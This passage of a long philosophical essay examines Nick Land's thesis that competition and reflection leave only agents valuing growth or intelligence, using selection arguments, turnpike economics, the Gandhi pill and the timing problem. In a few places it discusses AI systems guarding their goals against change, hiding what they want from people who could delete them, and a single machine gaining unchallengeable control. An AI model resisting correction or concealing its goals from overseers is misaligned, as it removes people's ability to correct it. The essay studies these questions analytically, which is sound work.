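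In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, Soubki and colleagues gave the answers a trait that the reward ignored. The trait became more common when it was correlated with good answers and less common when it was correlated with bad ones. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* explores a related "rich-get-richer" effect, in which a model's tendencies before reinforcement learning influence how training changes it.

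Soubki and colleagues' experiment on a small language model is a weaker counterexample to Land. They rewarded the model for correct answers to arithmetic questions with four options, and each question came with a hint from a user. Models whose hints had been right at least half the time during training came to follow almost every wrong hint too. But a hint that is right half the time is better than a guess among four options, so following hints had been a useful means, as collecting keys was.

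Their example from nature is the male widowbird's long tail, which they describe as a sign of fitness that doesn't itself produce more descendants. But in the 1982 experiment they cite, males with tails lengthened by glued-on feathers had more success in mating, which suggests that the tail does help. The females' preference for long tails is a better example. Females with this preference tend to mate with long-tailed males, so their young inherit genes for both the tail and the preference. If long-tailed sons then do well, genes for the preference spread along with genes for the tail, even if the preference doesn't benefit the females. The biologist Ronald Fisher, who proposed this process, supposed that the preference was useful at first. In 1981, Russell Lande used a mathematical model to show that it need not have been, because chance could start the process.

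The liking probably grew out of something useful, such as an ability to recognise males of the right species, and a follower of Land might answer that this makes it an overgrown means. But almost every trait has a useful ancestor, so if that is enough, the claim that values are overgrown means can hardly be false. It would also explain little about the liking for extra length, which never had to be useful to spread.

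### Whether history fixes what a goal is for

Some philosophers think a thing's history determines its present purpose. Ruth Millikan, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), argued that the proper function of a biological trait is, roughly, whatever its ancestors did that explains why copies of them spread. The function of a heart is to pump blood, even if a particular heart is too diseased to do it. The function of sperm is to fertilise eggs, though very few do. A follower of Land could argue that love is for spreading genes in this sense, whatever the lover believes, and that because it began as a means, it is still one.

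However, if evolutionary history determines which purposes are real, Land is wrong. All evolved traits share the function of helping organisms to reproduce, and this includes intelligence, fear of death and the appetite for resources as much as love. The Omohundro drives would then be means to reproduction and could not be the only real purposes.

Millikan's theory also gives desires a function of their own, which is to help bring about what is desired. Parental love spread because it led parents to look after their children, so looking after children is part of its function as well as something the parents want. Millikan distinguishes the purposes of a whole person from those of her parts. The blink reflex exists to protect the eye, but a patient at the optician's may be trying hard not to blink. Her reflex is older than her intention, but that doesn't mean she really wants to blink.

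A function is also a standard that a thing can fail to meet. Someone could reasonably say that the function of the agent's key-collecting habit was to open chests, and that the agent malfunctioned in the new mazes. But we would still need to know that it went after keys to predict where it would go next.

The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally assembling an exact copy of a man. Millikan accepts that on her theory the copy would have no purposes, because it has no history. But the copy would run into a burning house for the man's daughter and would not accept another child in her place. It therefore has a final goal that was never a means to anything.

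## Whether competition leaves only agents that pursue growth

Even if people and machines have final goals now, competition might eventually eliminate every agent except those whose final goal is growth. This is half of version (d) of the reduction thesis, and Land asserted it without comparing any actual rivals. The blogger lumpenspace tries to supply the missing argument in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, the 2026 post that concedes a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible.

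### The cost of carrying a goal

The argument begins with a machine that keeps making paperclips while becoming far more intelligent. People recognise a paperclip at their own scale as a piece of bent wire. If the machine came to describe the world in terms of deeper physics, it would have to work out which arrangements of matter still counted as paperclips, and do so again whenever its physics changed. It would also have to reject changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable, and defend itself against rivals without these burdens. A machine that valued capability itself would avoid this extra work, so it would win a ruthless enough race. The post's conclusion is therefore that the eventual winners will probably value intelligence rather than human morality or paperclips. Intelligence helps an animal in nearly all surroundings, unlike a specialised trait such as a claw.

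An older post, *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, makes a simpler version of the argument. If one of several AIs stopped making useless paperclips, it would save resources and eventually displace the others. The post compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point, since the pencil may stand for a while but won't right itself once it falls.

Several commenters under the 2026 post complained that none of this contradicts orthogonality. One read even Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis as a claim about what an engineer who deeply understood minds could build in a universe without rivals. The same commenter thought it trivially false that every goal is equally likely to come out of a competition. In reply, lumpenspace said that many people understand the thesis more broadly, and another participant reported a poll in which 14 of 16 people took it to imply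 little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. That sample is small, but anyone who uses orthogonality to predict which AIs will dominate does need a further argument.

The usual answer to the argument about overhead is that a machine can pursue a means just as well as an end. A machine that wants electricity to make paperclips will plan a power station in almost the same way as one that wants electricity for its own sake. Nearly all the work goes into the turbines and wiring, and very little into checking that the electricity will be available for paperclips. The 2026 post accepts this but objects that selection also depends on whether an agent's motives persist over the long run. However, it doesn't estimate the overhead, and the argument depends on how large the overhead is and whether it is ongoing.

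Other commenters doubted that the winners would be especially intelligent. Ants do very well without much intelligence, and small programs that copied themselves with few resources and took useful mechanisms from each other might overwhelm cleverer ones through speed and variety. The reply was that ants aren't competing with us for control of the universe, and if they were, we could change their surroundings faster than they could adapt. Another commenter pointed out that thinking uses energy, so competition should remove any intelligence whose benefits don't justify the energy it uses. The result might be a swarm of self-copying probes just clever enough to spread. Defenders of the post answered that intelligence also helps obtain energy, which is why humans control so much more of it than other animals.

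Intelligence has certainly helped agents grow so far, but at some point further thinking might use more resources than it gains. An agent that valued intelligence for its own sake would continue anyway. Like the paperclip maker, it would then be spending resources on a goal that slowed its growth, and it would lose to an agent that thought only as much as growth required. So even if competition favours growth, it doesn't follow that it favours Land's will-to-think.

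### What one per cent costs

Suppose two agents begin with the same capital, which grows by 5% each period. One reinvests everything, while the other spends 1% of its capital on paperclips at the end of every period. After n periods, the size of the paperclip maker relative to its rival is

0.99ⁿ

This is about 37% after 100 periods and 0.7% after 500, so even a small regular expense leaves an agent far behind if the competition lasts long enough. The growth rate cancels out, so the result would be the same whether both agents grew by 50% or not at all.

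If the paperclip maker instead reinvests everything until period 100 and only then starts spending, it stays exactly as large as its rival until then and ends up with far more paperclips. If both agents start with 1 unit of capital, the one that spends as it goes has spent about 12.5 units by period 100 and has 48.1 left. Even if it then turns all of that into paperclips, it will have used only 60.7 units, whereas the one that waited has 131.5 to use. A paperclip maximiser therefore has a reason to save even if it has no rivals.

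While it waits, the machine still has to spend capital keeping its idea of a paperclip up to date. If this took 1% of its capital every period, the machine would shrink relative to its rival just as before. But once it has worked out what a paperclip is in the new physics, it can copy the answer to all its factories, so this spending needn't grow with the machine. Suppose it starts with 1 unit of capital and spends 0.01 units each period, however large it becomes. At 5% growth, spending this forever is equivalent to giving up 0.01/0.05 = 0.2 units at the start. Its size relative to its rival therefore falls towards 80%, which leaves it at a disadvantage but doesn't eliminate it.

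### Spreading to the stars

Carl Shulman (2012), in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*, imagines two civilisations that start to colonise an otherwise empty region of space at the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman thinks the Eudaimonians would take almost as much space as the Locusts, because they could also expand at close to top speed until they reached the most distant galaxies within range, and only then start creating happy people.

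The Eudaimonians' probes would have to carry instructions for what to do in the end. But any such probe already needs an AI, star maps and vast technical knowledge, so the instructions might add only a billionth to its data, and the data would be a small part of its mass. Shulman suggests this might slow the probe by a trillionth. When the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, and chance events such as meteorite impacts would make more difference than that. If we replace 1% with a trillionth in the paperclip calculation, the relative size takes a trillion periods to fall to 37%.

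Even a trillionth would be decisive in a race that never ended, but the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies away from us, so a civilisation can reach only those within some billions of light years. The Eudaimonians will eventually have nowhere left to expand, and can then start using their resources for what they value. They must also still have the same values by then. Living things make copying errors in every generation, but computers can compare several copies of their instructions and correct the differences, so Shulman expects harmful mutations to be far rarer.

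The Locusts might gain a little speed by wasting resources, for instance by taking solar systems apart to fuel their rockets. At first the Eudaimonians would do this too, because a small gain in speed would win them more star systems than it used up. They would stop as unclaimed space ran out, while the Locusts would carry on. A commenter agreed that this could work but thought it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

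Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, discusses this idea as the AI researcher Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that agents with good values can copy whatever their rivals do to gain resources, and differ only in how they use them at the end. Carlsmith suspects that locust-like agents are an exception. Suppose that burning a whole galaxy would make the trip to the next one 1% faster. The Eudaimonians and a paperclip maximiser would both rather keep the galaxy, so they could agree not to burn it. The Locusts would have no reason to agree, because they have no use for a galaxy except to burn it. How much the others would lose depends on how much speed burning a galaxy would actually add, which is a question for physicists.

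### An economy in which everything is a means

Mathematical economists have studied a similar problem in factory production since the middle of the twentieth century. John von Neumann's *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945) describes an economy where goods are made mainly from each other, often in a circle, so that one good helps to make a second and the second helps to make the first. *Notes on Economic Growth and Price Equilibrium* (Peskin, 2019) explains that the model has no separate consumers, only processes that turn some goods into others. The workers' food is an input, like coal. The model is about as close as economics comes to Land's picture of the world, because every good in it is a means of producing goods.

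For example, suppose one robot and one generator work as a pair, and each pair can make either one new robot or one new generator per period. Nothing wears out, and we allow fractions of a machine. An economy with 10 of each can make 5 more of each in the first period, so it grows by half every period, to 15 of each after one period and 22½ after two. No other mixture can grow faster for long, because a robot without a generator does nothing. Von Neumann proved that, under his assumptions, an economy of this general kind has a fastest rate of balanced growth, at which all its goods increase in the same proportion.

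The model also has prices. In the example, a robot and a generator cost the same and the interest rate is 50%, since a pair worth 2 units becomes machines worth 3 a period later. These prices are only relative, because everything still balances if we double or halve them all. A trader can use them to work out how many generators to accept for a robot, but they don't give anyone a reason to want either, so they don't show that means can have value without any end.

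We can add consumers to the model and recover the arithmetic of the paperclip maker. According to the HET Website's *Von Neumann System*, if the owners of capital earn a return r and consume a share c of their profits, the economy grows at the rate

g = (1 − c)r

Wealth grows as fast as the return allows only if its owners consume none of their profits. At a return of 5%, owners who consume a fifth of their profits increase their wealth by 4% a period. After 100 periods, they have about 38% as much as owners who started with the same amount and consumed nothing.

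### The turnpike theorem

Now suppose the economy has an owner whose final goal is to have as many robots as possible after ten periods. She starts with one robot and one generator. If she makes only robots from the start, she will end with 11, because she has only one generator to power them. Her best plan is to make equal numbers of robots and generators for nine periods, which gives her about 38 of each, and then make only robots in the tenth, which leaves her with about 77. She can't do better, because the total number of machines can grow by at most half in a period, and in the last period she can make at most one new robot for each generator. An owner who wanted generators could follow the same plan for nine periods and make only generators in the tenth.

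If she started with 10 robots and only 2 generators, she should begin by making generators, even though she wants only robots. She would make 2 in the first period and 4 in the second. In the third she would make 5 generators and 3 robots, giving her 13 of each. From then on, she could increase both by half every period.

Economists call the fastest-growth path a turnpike, an American word for a toll motorway. A driver on a long journey goes out of her way to join the motorway, stays on it for most of the distance and leaves it near her destination. Similarly, long, efficient paths stay near the path of fastest growth most of the time, as Keeler (1970) sums up the theory in *A Twisted Turnpike*. Encyclopedia.com's *Optimal Growth* credits Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow with first explaining this property in 1958, and traces it to von Neumann's paper. Their proof covered only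 paths near the turnpike in an economy with two sectors, and it had a gap. In 1961 Roy Radner proved a more general theorem for plans judged only by their final state.

Radner's method relies on the same arithmetic that ruined the paperclip maker. Suppose that each period spent far from the turnpike costs the owner at least 1% of the wealth she could otherwise have had, measured in the turnpike's prices. Suppose that some plan, such as joining the turnpike quickly and leaving at the end, gets her half of the most that anyone could achieve. A plan that spends 69 or more periods far from the turnpike gets her less than half, since 0.99⁶⁹ is just under 0.5. The best plan therefore spends at most 68 periods far from it, whether the journey lasts 100 periods or 10,000, and this is a tiny fraction of a long journey.

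The proof assumes that technology stays the same, which is unrealistic for an economy of self-improving machines. Keeler examined how much of the theory still holds if production possibilities change over time. Under certain conditions, the prices that go with long efficient paths become increasingly alike. Owners with different final goals would then come to agree on how many robots a generator is worth, even as the ways of making both kept changing.

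### The same route to different places

The turnpike theorem supports Land on how agents behave on the way to their goals. An owner who wants robots, an owner who wants generators and one who wants only growth can all behave alike for nine periods out of ten. Competition during those nine periods can't favour the owner who wants only growth, because selection acts on what agents do and all three do the same. It does eliminate an owner who makes only robots from the start, but because she pursues her goal badly rather than because she wants robots.

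The turnpike theorem counts against Land's view of final goals. In the last period the owners leave the turnpike in different directions, which they would have no reason to do if growth had been their only real purpose. In the discussion of the 2026 post, a commenter sympathetic to Land considered a paperclip maximiser that keeps improving its intelligence until near the end of the universe and then starts making paperclips. The commenter called this an edge case for Land's theory, but it is the normal case in the turnpike theorem, which is about plans with a final goal and a last date.

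Land could fairly reply that the last date may be billions of years away. People who lose their planet to an expanding machine will hardly care whether it pursues growth for its own sake or to make paperclips later. The theorem therefore matters to anyone who has to live alongside such a machine, but the two goals are still different.

Without a deadline, an agent that wants paperclips might never act differently from one that wants only growth. If its capital could grow by 5% a period forever, it would always get more paperclips by waiting one more period, so it would never make any. Shulman's limit on the galaxies anyone can reach gives it a reason to stop waiting.

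### When an agent can't wait

Some goals require spending resources now. A mother who wants her children to have a happy childhood can't save the money until they are forty. Carlsmith notes that agents with good values may also have to protect frail human beings, or may refuse to lie and steal even when their rivals do. Such goals put an agent at a disadvantage while it is competing.

How far an agent that protects people falls behind depends on whether the cost of protecting them grows as the agent does. Feeding ten billion people takes much the same amount of food however rich the agent becomes, so this resembles the fixed cost that left the paperclip maker at 80% of its rival's size. If the number of people grew in proportion to the economy, the cost would take a constant share of the agent's resources, and in the long run the agent would be negligible compared with a rival that protected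 nobody.

People who value consumption throughout their lives also have a turnpike, but it isn't the path of fastest growth. In the version on the HET Website's *Optimal Growth* page, an economy with a distant final date stays close to the steady state that would be optimal with no final date, where people consume as well as invest. Under the theorem, agents therefore follow the fastest-growth path only if they care solely about what they have at the end.

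An impatient agent will also fall behind. If its discount rate γ is 0.9, a unit of capital that becomes 1.05 units next period is worth only 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945 to it now, so it prefers to spend everything immediately. At 5% growth, waiting is worthwhile only if γ is above about 0.952. Competition will therefore tend to eliminate impatient agents, but a patient paperclip maker has just as good a chance as a patient agent that values growth for its own sake. The risk of losing capital has a similar effect. Waiting is still worthwhile with a 1% chance of losing everything each period, since 0.99 × 1.05 is more than 1, but not with a 6% chance, since 0.94 × 1.05 is less than 1.

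Endless rivalry is the exception to the turnpike theorem that most helps Land's argument. The theorem assumes that nobody attacks the owner when she stops building up her capital and starts spending it. But if the paperclip maker turns its factories into paperclips while its rival keeps building weapons, the rival can take the paperclips and melt them down. If this threat never ends, there may never be a safe time to start spending, and the agents that survive may be those that never wanted to spend.

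A commenter raised this problem with Shulman, arguing that unless a civilisation could defend its star systems using few resources, attack and defence would use up everything it had. Shulman replied that stars are far apart, so although the need for defence might prevent very slow plans, such as drawing energy from a star system over trillions of years, a civilisation could at least use its resources quickly before anyone arrived. This reply works well for agents that want to have made paperclips or lived happy lives, but less well for those that want their paperclips to last.

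It is uncertain whether anyone can defend a star system with few resources. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk gave a probability of about 80% that defence has the advantage in space, because an attacker has to send everything across enormous distances, while whoever arrives first can build defences on the spot. The same commenter acknowledged that the most efficient large structures might be easy to hit because they couldn't move quickly enough. If so, a defender would have to give up efficiency for safety.

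Competition can also reward serving others rather than taking things from them. A member of Carlsmith's audience pointed out that firms compete to give customers what they want. An AI that grew by selling people medicines and films would be serving their final goals, whatever its own goals were. Carlsmith replied that markets respond to buyers in proportion to their resources, so if the buyers were machines that wanted staples and paperclips, the market would supply those. A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* suggested that if AI developed slowly and people deleted any system that tried to do harm, the survivors would tend to be friendly. This would work only while people could delete the systems and the systems couldn't hide what they wanted. But in both cases, the agents that grow are the ones that suit whoever is choosing between them, and these may not be the ones that most want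 to grow.

### A single dominant agent

Competition also stops if somebody wins. A machine with a pointless goal might become powerful enough to prevent anyone from ever challenging it, and could then pursue that goal indefinitely. The 2026 post treats this as the strongest objection to its argument. It argues that a machine in sole control would still need intelligence to repair itself, watch for new threats and police its own descendants.

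That gives the machine a reason to remain intelligent, but not to give up paperclips. The figure of 0.7% after 500 periods comes from comparing the paperclip maker with a rival that spent nothing. An agent that spends 1% of its capital each period still grows by almost 4%, and without a rival it cannot fall behind.

A commenter suggested that it might not be hard for a single agent to gain control, since the largest organisations on Earth seem to have controlled a growing share of its resources over time. lumpenspace replied that Rome, the Mongol khanate and the British Empire had each dominated a smaller world without escaping selection. The British Empire helped produce the Industrial Revolution, then stagnated and dissolved, and its former parts competed in its place. On this view, a dominant agent must either keep growing in intelligence or break up.

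These examples are weaker than they look, because empires had foreign rivals and their rulers died and left power to people with other aims. A machine that could make exact copies of itself and correct errors in them would have neither problem to the same degree. Its greatest danger might come from its own factories. If each factory kept what it produced, one that secretly made no paperclips would grow faster than the others and might eventually take over. The machine could prevent this by collecting and redistributing everything the factories produced, so that cheating brought no growth, but it would have to detect factories that hid what they had.

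Carlsmith is not sure such control is possible, because selection can happen at many levels, including inside the agent that is trying to stop it. He also thinks the best futures would require people to restrict competition from agents that value only power and growth. But he finds these restrictions frightening because they could lead to tyranny or stagnation.

If one agent does end the competition, the outcome depends on how long the competition has lasted. An agent that spends 1% of its capital each period still has 82% of its rival's size after 20 periods. If it had started six periods before its rival, it would be slightly ahead and could win with its arbitrary goal intact.

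## Whether thinking further would dissolve fixed goals

Even an agent with no rivals left might give up the goal of making paperclips after thinking about it for long enough. Land expects this of any superintelligence, because he thinks it would examine its goals and drop any stupid ones. The usual objection is that an intelligent agent can foresee that its goals might change, and that its present goals give it a reason to prevent this.

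### Gandhi and the two pills

Yudkowsky illustrated the objection with a story about Gandhi, who does not want anyone to be killed. Someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi knows that he would probably commit murder if he took it, and he refuses because he judges that prospect by what he wants now. It doesn't matter to him that he would be pleased with the results after taking the pill.

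Gandhi doesn't need any special attachment to his own values to refuse the pill. If a kidnapper would kill a thousand hostages unless Gandhi took it, and the police could safely lock Gandhi up afterwards, he would have a good reason to take it. By the substitution test, then, keeping his values was a means to keeping people alive.

*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* argues that an agent that cares only about maximising some utility function will never choose an action that it predicts would alter that function, because it would then stop maximising the original. The hostage example shows that "never" is too strong, but the argument works in ordinary cases. Omohundro included protecting the goal from change among the drives he described, and *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) explains that nobody has to program such drives in, since they follow from the assumption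 that the system pursues some goal rationally.

People don't protect everything they want, however. A commenter on *To what degree do we have goals* would refuse to press a button that removed the desire for peace on earth, but would gladly press one that removed a desire for heroin, and would then consider the problem solved. Someone addicted to heroin has other goals, such as health and friendship, which the craving obstructs. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the related point that survival may help with one of an agent's goals without helping with the whole set. Similarly, keeping a goal nearly always helps with that goal, but an agent with several goals may do better overall by getting rid of one.

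Land thinks the story of the murder pill hinders thought, and in "Will-to-Think" he replaces it with a pill that would greatly enhance Gandhi's mind but might alter his values. Nobody could anticipate the changes, because only someone who had already taken the pill could think them through. Land calls the choice "a Boolean dilemma", meaning that Gandhi must either trust intelligence above everything else or refuse to. He calls refusal self-contradictory. He also calls it "actually (historically) unsustainable", which is a claim about competition.

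Like the patient who consults a surgeon, Gandhi can rely on his intelligence to decide without putting it first. Say that he expects to save 10 lives without the pill. With it he would be ten times as effective, so he would save 100 people if he still wanted to, kill 100 if his concern for life were reversed, and do neither if he lost interest. If q is the probability that he keeps his concern and r is the probability that it is reversed, the pill saves an expected

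100 × (q − r)

lives. He should take it if q − r is more than 0.1. With q at 50% and r at 10%, the pill saves 40 lives on average and he should take it. With q at 30% and r at 25%, it saves only 5, and he should refuse. He has thought equally hard in both cases, and neither answer contradicts anything he relied on to reach it.

Land would say that Gandhi can't know q or r, because only the enhanced Gandhi could work them out. Even if that's true, not knowing what a pill will do gives Gandhi little reason to take it. Land must also assume that a more intelligent mind's values are better, not just different.

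He makes this assumption harder to defend by treating intelligence as a guide to doing the right thing. People want a guide because of where it will take them, so someone could trust intelligence more than any other guide and still want it only as a means to doing right.

How far Gandhi should trust his later self also depends on how the change happens. If he gives up some of his views because he has discovered a fact or found a mistake in his reasoning, the present Gandhi could well be glad to give them up too. But the pill might instead damage whatever part of his brain supports sympathy, and the damaged Gandhi might then argue brilliantly that sympathy is foolish. Land's description of the pill covers both cases.

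### Other ways to become more intelligent

In *Book review* (2024), Taylor, writing as jessicata, was inclined to agree with Land and take the pill. Taylor argues that values people have thought about are better than values they haven't, and that freezing unexamined values would be stupid.

A commenter under the review objected that Gandhi has more than two options. He could look for other ways to become more intelligent and choose the one least likely to subvert his values. He could first try to find out what it means to preserve or subvert a value. Or he could study which methods of thinking tend to lead to correct philosophical conclusions before applying them to what he cares about.

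Taylor replied that the pill isn't very realistic, but that in practice doing all this philosophy would change Gandhi's values. The commenter wasn't convinced, because some people think about the foundations of ethics, conclude that there are no moral facts, and decide to keep the values they have. The commenter considered these people overconfident, but thought their example showed that nobody yet knows whether correct thinking must change a person's values.

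Taylor is probably right that years of philosophy would change most people somewhat. But with this reply Taylor gives up Land's dilemma. A man who studies for years can consider each change, reject the ones he finds no reason for, and ask his friends whether he has become cruel. He doesn't have to accept all the changes at once, as he would with the pill.

Another participant offered evidence that intelligence pushes values in a particular direction. Curiosity and the desire for complexity seem to increase with intelligence from a thermostat to a mosquito, a rat, a chimpanzee and a human. But the animals all evolved on one planet, where curiosity presumably helped their ancestors find food and mates. Chess programs, which don't share that history, have become far stronger since the 1990s and still only look for good moves. Skill at a single game may not amount to intelligence, but the example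 makes it less obvious that the animals' curiosity comes from their intelligence rather than their shared past.

### The timing problem

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, by the philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, denies that means-end reasoning requires Gandhi to refuse the first pill, though many writers have seen refusal as the only rational choice. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing ends for good reasons). Bostrom's convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality, so its defenders can't say that an agent should keep a goal because it is good.

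One of their examples concerns Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. Before bed on Monday, she decides to drop this goal. On Tuesday a friend offers her cake and she declines. Nobody offered her cake on Monday, and by Tuesday she no longer had the goal, so she never failed to take a required means to a goal she had at the time.

In the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan stressed how limited this conclusion is. Keeping a goal is usually rational, because it usually makes an agent more likely to achieve that goal. The claim is only that dropping the goal isn't irrational, which doesn't imply that agents will drop their goals. The claim doesn't apply to a machine that can't change its goal, since such a machine needs no reason to keep it. Southan also set aside cases where losing a goal would make the agent unhappy, because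 a superintelligence might have no well-being to lose.

A critic in the discussion answered with a case adapted from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. She knows this but doesn't press the button. On Southan's view, she is never irrational. The critic thinks she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because at that moment she still wants the wall to be blue and is rejecting something necessary for it. Her irrationality doesn't come from the wall staying white, since if she had pressed the button and rain had ruined the paint, she would have failed without being irrational.

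The paper anticipates this objection. It accepts that Marian would normally be irrational to deprive herself today of something she needs tomorrow, for instance by throwing away her brushes. But it treats the goal itself as an exception, because once the goal is gone, the white wall is no longer a failure to achieve any of her goals.

How convincing this exception is depends on what Marian wants. If she wants the wall to be blue next week, she has the same reason to protect her goal as the machine had when it learned that an engineer would make it indifferent to ice. The exception makes more sense if all she wants is to avoid failing at her goals, because losing a goal is one way to avoid failing at it.

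### How an agent judges its own future

Some of the commenters expressed this difference mathematically. Let V₀ be the score that an agent's present goal gives to each state of the world, and let V₁, V₂ and so on be the scores given by whatever goals it will have on later days. An agent that judges the whole future by its present goal tries to maximise

V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + …

where s₁ is the state of the world on the first day, s₂ the state on the second, and so on. An agent that judges each day by the goal it will have on that day tries to maximise

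V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + …

Suppose a machine makes 10 paperclips a day and could switch after the first day to baking cakes. It would bake 30 cakes on the second day, each scoring 1 under its new goal. If it keeps its goal, it scores 20 over the two days by either rule. If it switches, it scores 10 + 0 = 10 by the first rule, which counts only paperclips, and 10 + 30 = 40 by the second, which also counts the cakes. The machine will therefore protect its goal if it uses the first rule and change it if it uses the second. One commenter observed that a machine using the second rule would give itself goals that are very easy to achieve.

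Other commenters suspected that the paper was really about short-sighted agents. A machine that considers only today's output gets 10 paperclips whether or not it switches goals, so it has no reason to keep its goal. Southan denied this, arguing that an agent could consider the entire future, see that its old goal will go unfulfilled, and still regard this as irrelevant because it will no longer have the goal. Ronya, for example, might count a failure only if she still has the goal when it happens. She would then expect no failures whether she keeps her goal and eats the cake or drops the goal and declines the cake.

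The disagreement is therefore about what having a goal involves. One commenter wanted to reserve "terminal goal" for caring about something the way Gandhi cares about not murdering, which includes not wanting to stop caring. Southan defines it more broadly as any goal that isn't instrumental, since a superintelligence may not care about things the way people do. Another commenter doubted that a goal can exist without desire. An employee who says her goal is to finish a report, but has no desire to finish it, doesn't really have that goal.

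Under Southan's definition, which is close to the one used here, the paper is right that having a final goal doesn't logically guarantee a reason to keep it. But an agent that wants the world to be a certain way, and judges the future by that preference, does have such a reason. Southan agreed that future AI systems could plausibly have such preferences, because people have them and present systems seem to. That would be evidence about particular minds, whereas Bostrom and Omohundro wanted a conclusion about nearly any intelligent agent.

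Andreou (2023) discusses an idea from the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum that raises another difficulty for Southan's argument: someone can be irrational over a period of time without being irrational at any moment in it. A novelist might want to finish a book before she dies, but decide every morning that one day off will do no harm. She is right each time, and she never writes the book. If Tenenbaum is correct, we can't infer that Ronya was rational over time from the fact that she was rational at every moment. But Ronya doesn't want cake the whole time, as the novelist wants to write her book, so the idea exposes a gap in the argument without refuting it.

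Agents may also keep their goals for reasons that have little to do with this dispute. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly suggest in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* that people's attachment to their chosen goals saves mental effort, protects them from distraction, and keeps them motivated when any reward is far away. These are good reasons for Marian not to reconsider the colour of the wall every hour, but weaker reasons for keeping a goal forever.

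The timing problem removes an obstacle to Land's argument, but it gives no reason to think that reflection leads towards intelligence. If rationality required every agent to guard its goals, a paperclip maximiser could never rationally give up wanting paperclips. Southan and colleagues allow it to, but they give it no reason to want intelligence instead of, say, staples. An agent whose only goal was to become more intelligent could also drop that goal, and it would be no more irrational than Ronya.

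### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

Taylor argues for the obliqueness thesis, which holds that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents' values converge. The word "orthogonality" comes from a picture of a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, at right angles, so that an agent can move along one without moving along the other. Land's position would be a diagonal, on which goals change with intelligence until every agent wants the same thing. Taylor proposes an angle in between. Taylor also argues that agents don't divide neatly into beliefs, which thinking improves, and values, which it leaves alone.

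Some of this is easy to accept, since some goals require a certain amount of intelligence. An animal that can't do mathematics can't value an elegant proof, and a rabbit presumably has no preference about how to arrange the stars.

Taylor's argument from bounded rationality, the rationality possible for agents with limited computing power, goes further. In decision theory, an ideal agent has consistent preferences, so nobody can exploit it with a money pump, a series of trades that it accepts one by one and that is certain to leave it poorer. Real agents can't check all their preferences for consistency. For example, a woman might pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if 8,633 is prime. She is sure to lose her money, because 8,633 is 89 × 97. She could find this out with some division, but other calculations are too long for her, or any computer, to finish. Agents therefore become more consistent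 as they become more intelligent, and their preferences change as a result.

An orthogonalist can reply that the woman's final goal hasn't changed. She wanted the ticket for the money, and she learned from the division that it was a poor way to get any. This seems right in her case. Taylor answers that a limited agent's beliefs and desires are hard to separate, partly because different combinations of the two can lead to the same behavior. His answer is more persuasive in the case of someone who has never considered whether she wants friends for their company or for their own sake, because she may have no settled final goal before she thinks about it.

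### When an agent's concepts change

The second argument starts from the premise that agents have to describe their goals in terms of how they think the world works. If they learn that it works differently, the description may no longer fit. For example, a sculptor might have the final goal that her two monuments, one on Earth and one on Mars, be unveiled at the same moment. She then learns from relativity that observers moving relative to each other can disagree about which events happen at the same moment. If the planets are 225 million kilometres apart and the unveilings are simultaneous for people on Earth, they are about seven minutes apart for a passenger flying from one planet to the other at half the speed of light.

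The sculptor has to decide whose measurements count, and her original goal doesn't settle this because she never imagined there was anything to decide. She could choose the measurements made on Earth, or she could decide that she really wanted people on both planets to celebrate together, and arrange a party instead.

Taylor compared the problem to discovering that a house has more rooms than one thought, connected in different ways. If the new map only added detail to the old one, everything on the old map would have an obvious place on the new one. Otherwise, we have to stretch the old map to make it fit. A commenter who had written about such crises hoped there might be a general method for carrying an agent's values from one picture of the world to another. Taylor considered choosing the translation that distorts the old values least, but doubted that reason alone could tell us how to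 measure distortion, and the choice of measure looks like another preference.

This is Taylor's best argument, because it shows how learning can force an agent to make choices about its final goal. But it gives little support to Land. The sculptor's new goal is still about her monuments, and nothing she learned about relativity gave her a reason to want more intelligence for its own sake. Two sculptors who began with the same goal could also make different choices and end up with different goals.

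The argument is also compatible with the weak form of orthogonality. Another commenter pointed out that an arbitrarily intelligent agent could still, through some path of learning, end up with any coherent goal that makes sense in an accurate picture of the world. Taylor argues against the strong form and the common use of it to predict the goals of advanced AI.

### What ideal agents can still disagree about

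Taylor rejects Land's diagonal because even ideally rational agents would have free parameters, or features that rationality doesn't fix. The most important is the utility function. The standard axioms of decision theory require an agent's preferences to be consistent, and a machine that wants only paperclips can satisfy them as well as one that wants only staples. Thinking harder may remove inconsistencies from each machine's preferences, but once the preferences are consistent, the axioms give neither machine a reason to change them.

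Beliefs can have free parameters too. Taylor models a bounded reasoner as a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it calculates. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of axioms of the usual kind that is strong enough for arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. A logical inductor's probability for such a statement eventually settles, but the axioms don't determine its value. One inductor might settle on 0.3 and another on 0.7. If an action would gain 50 units of value if the statement were true and lose 50 if it were false, the first inductor would expect to lose 20 units and the second to gain 20, so they could act differently however long they thought. Taylor says only that such statements might hypothetically affect what an agent does, and it is hard to think of a practical case.

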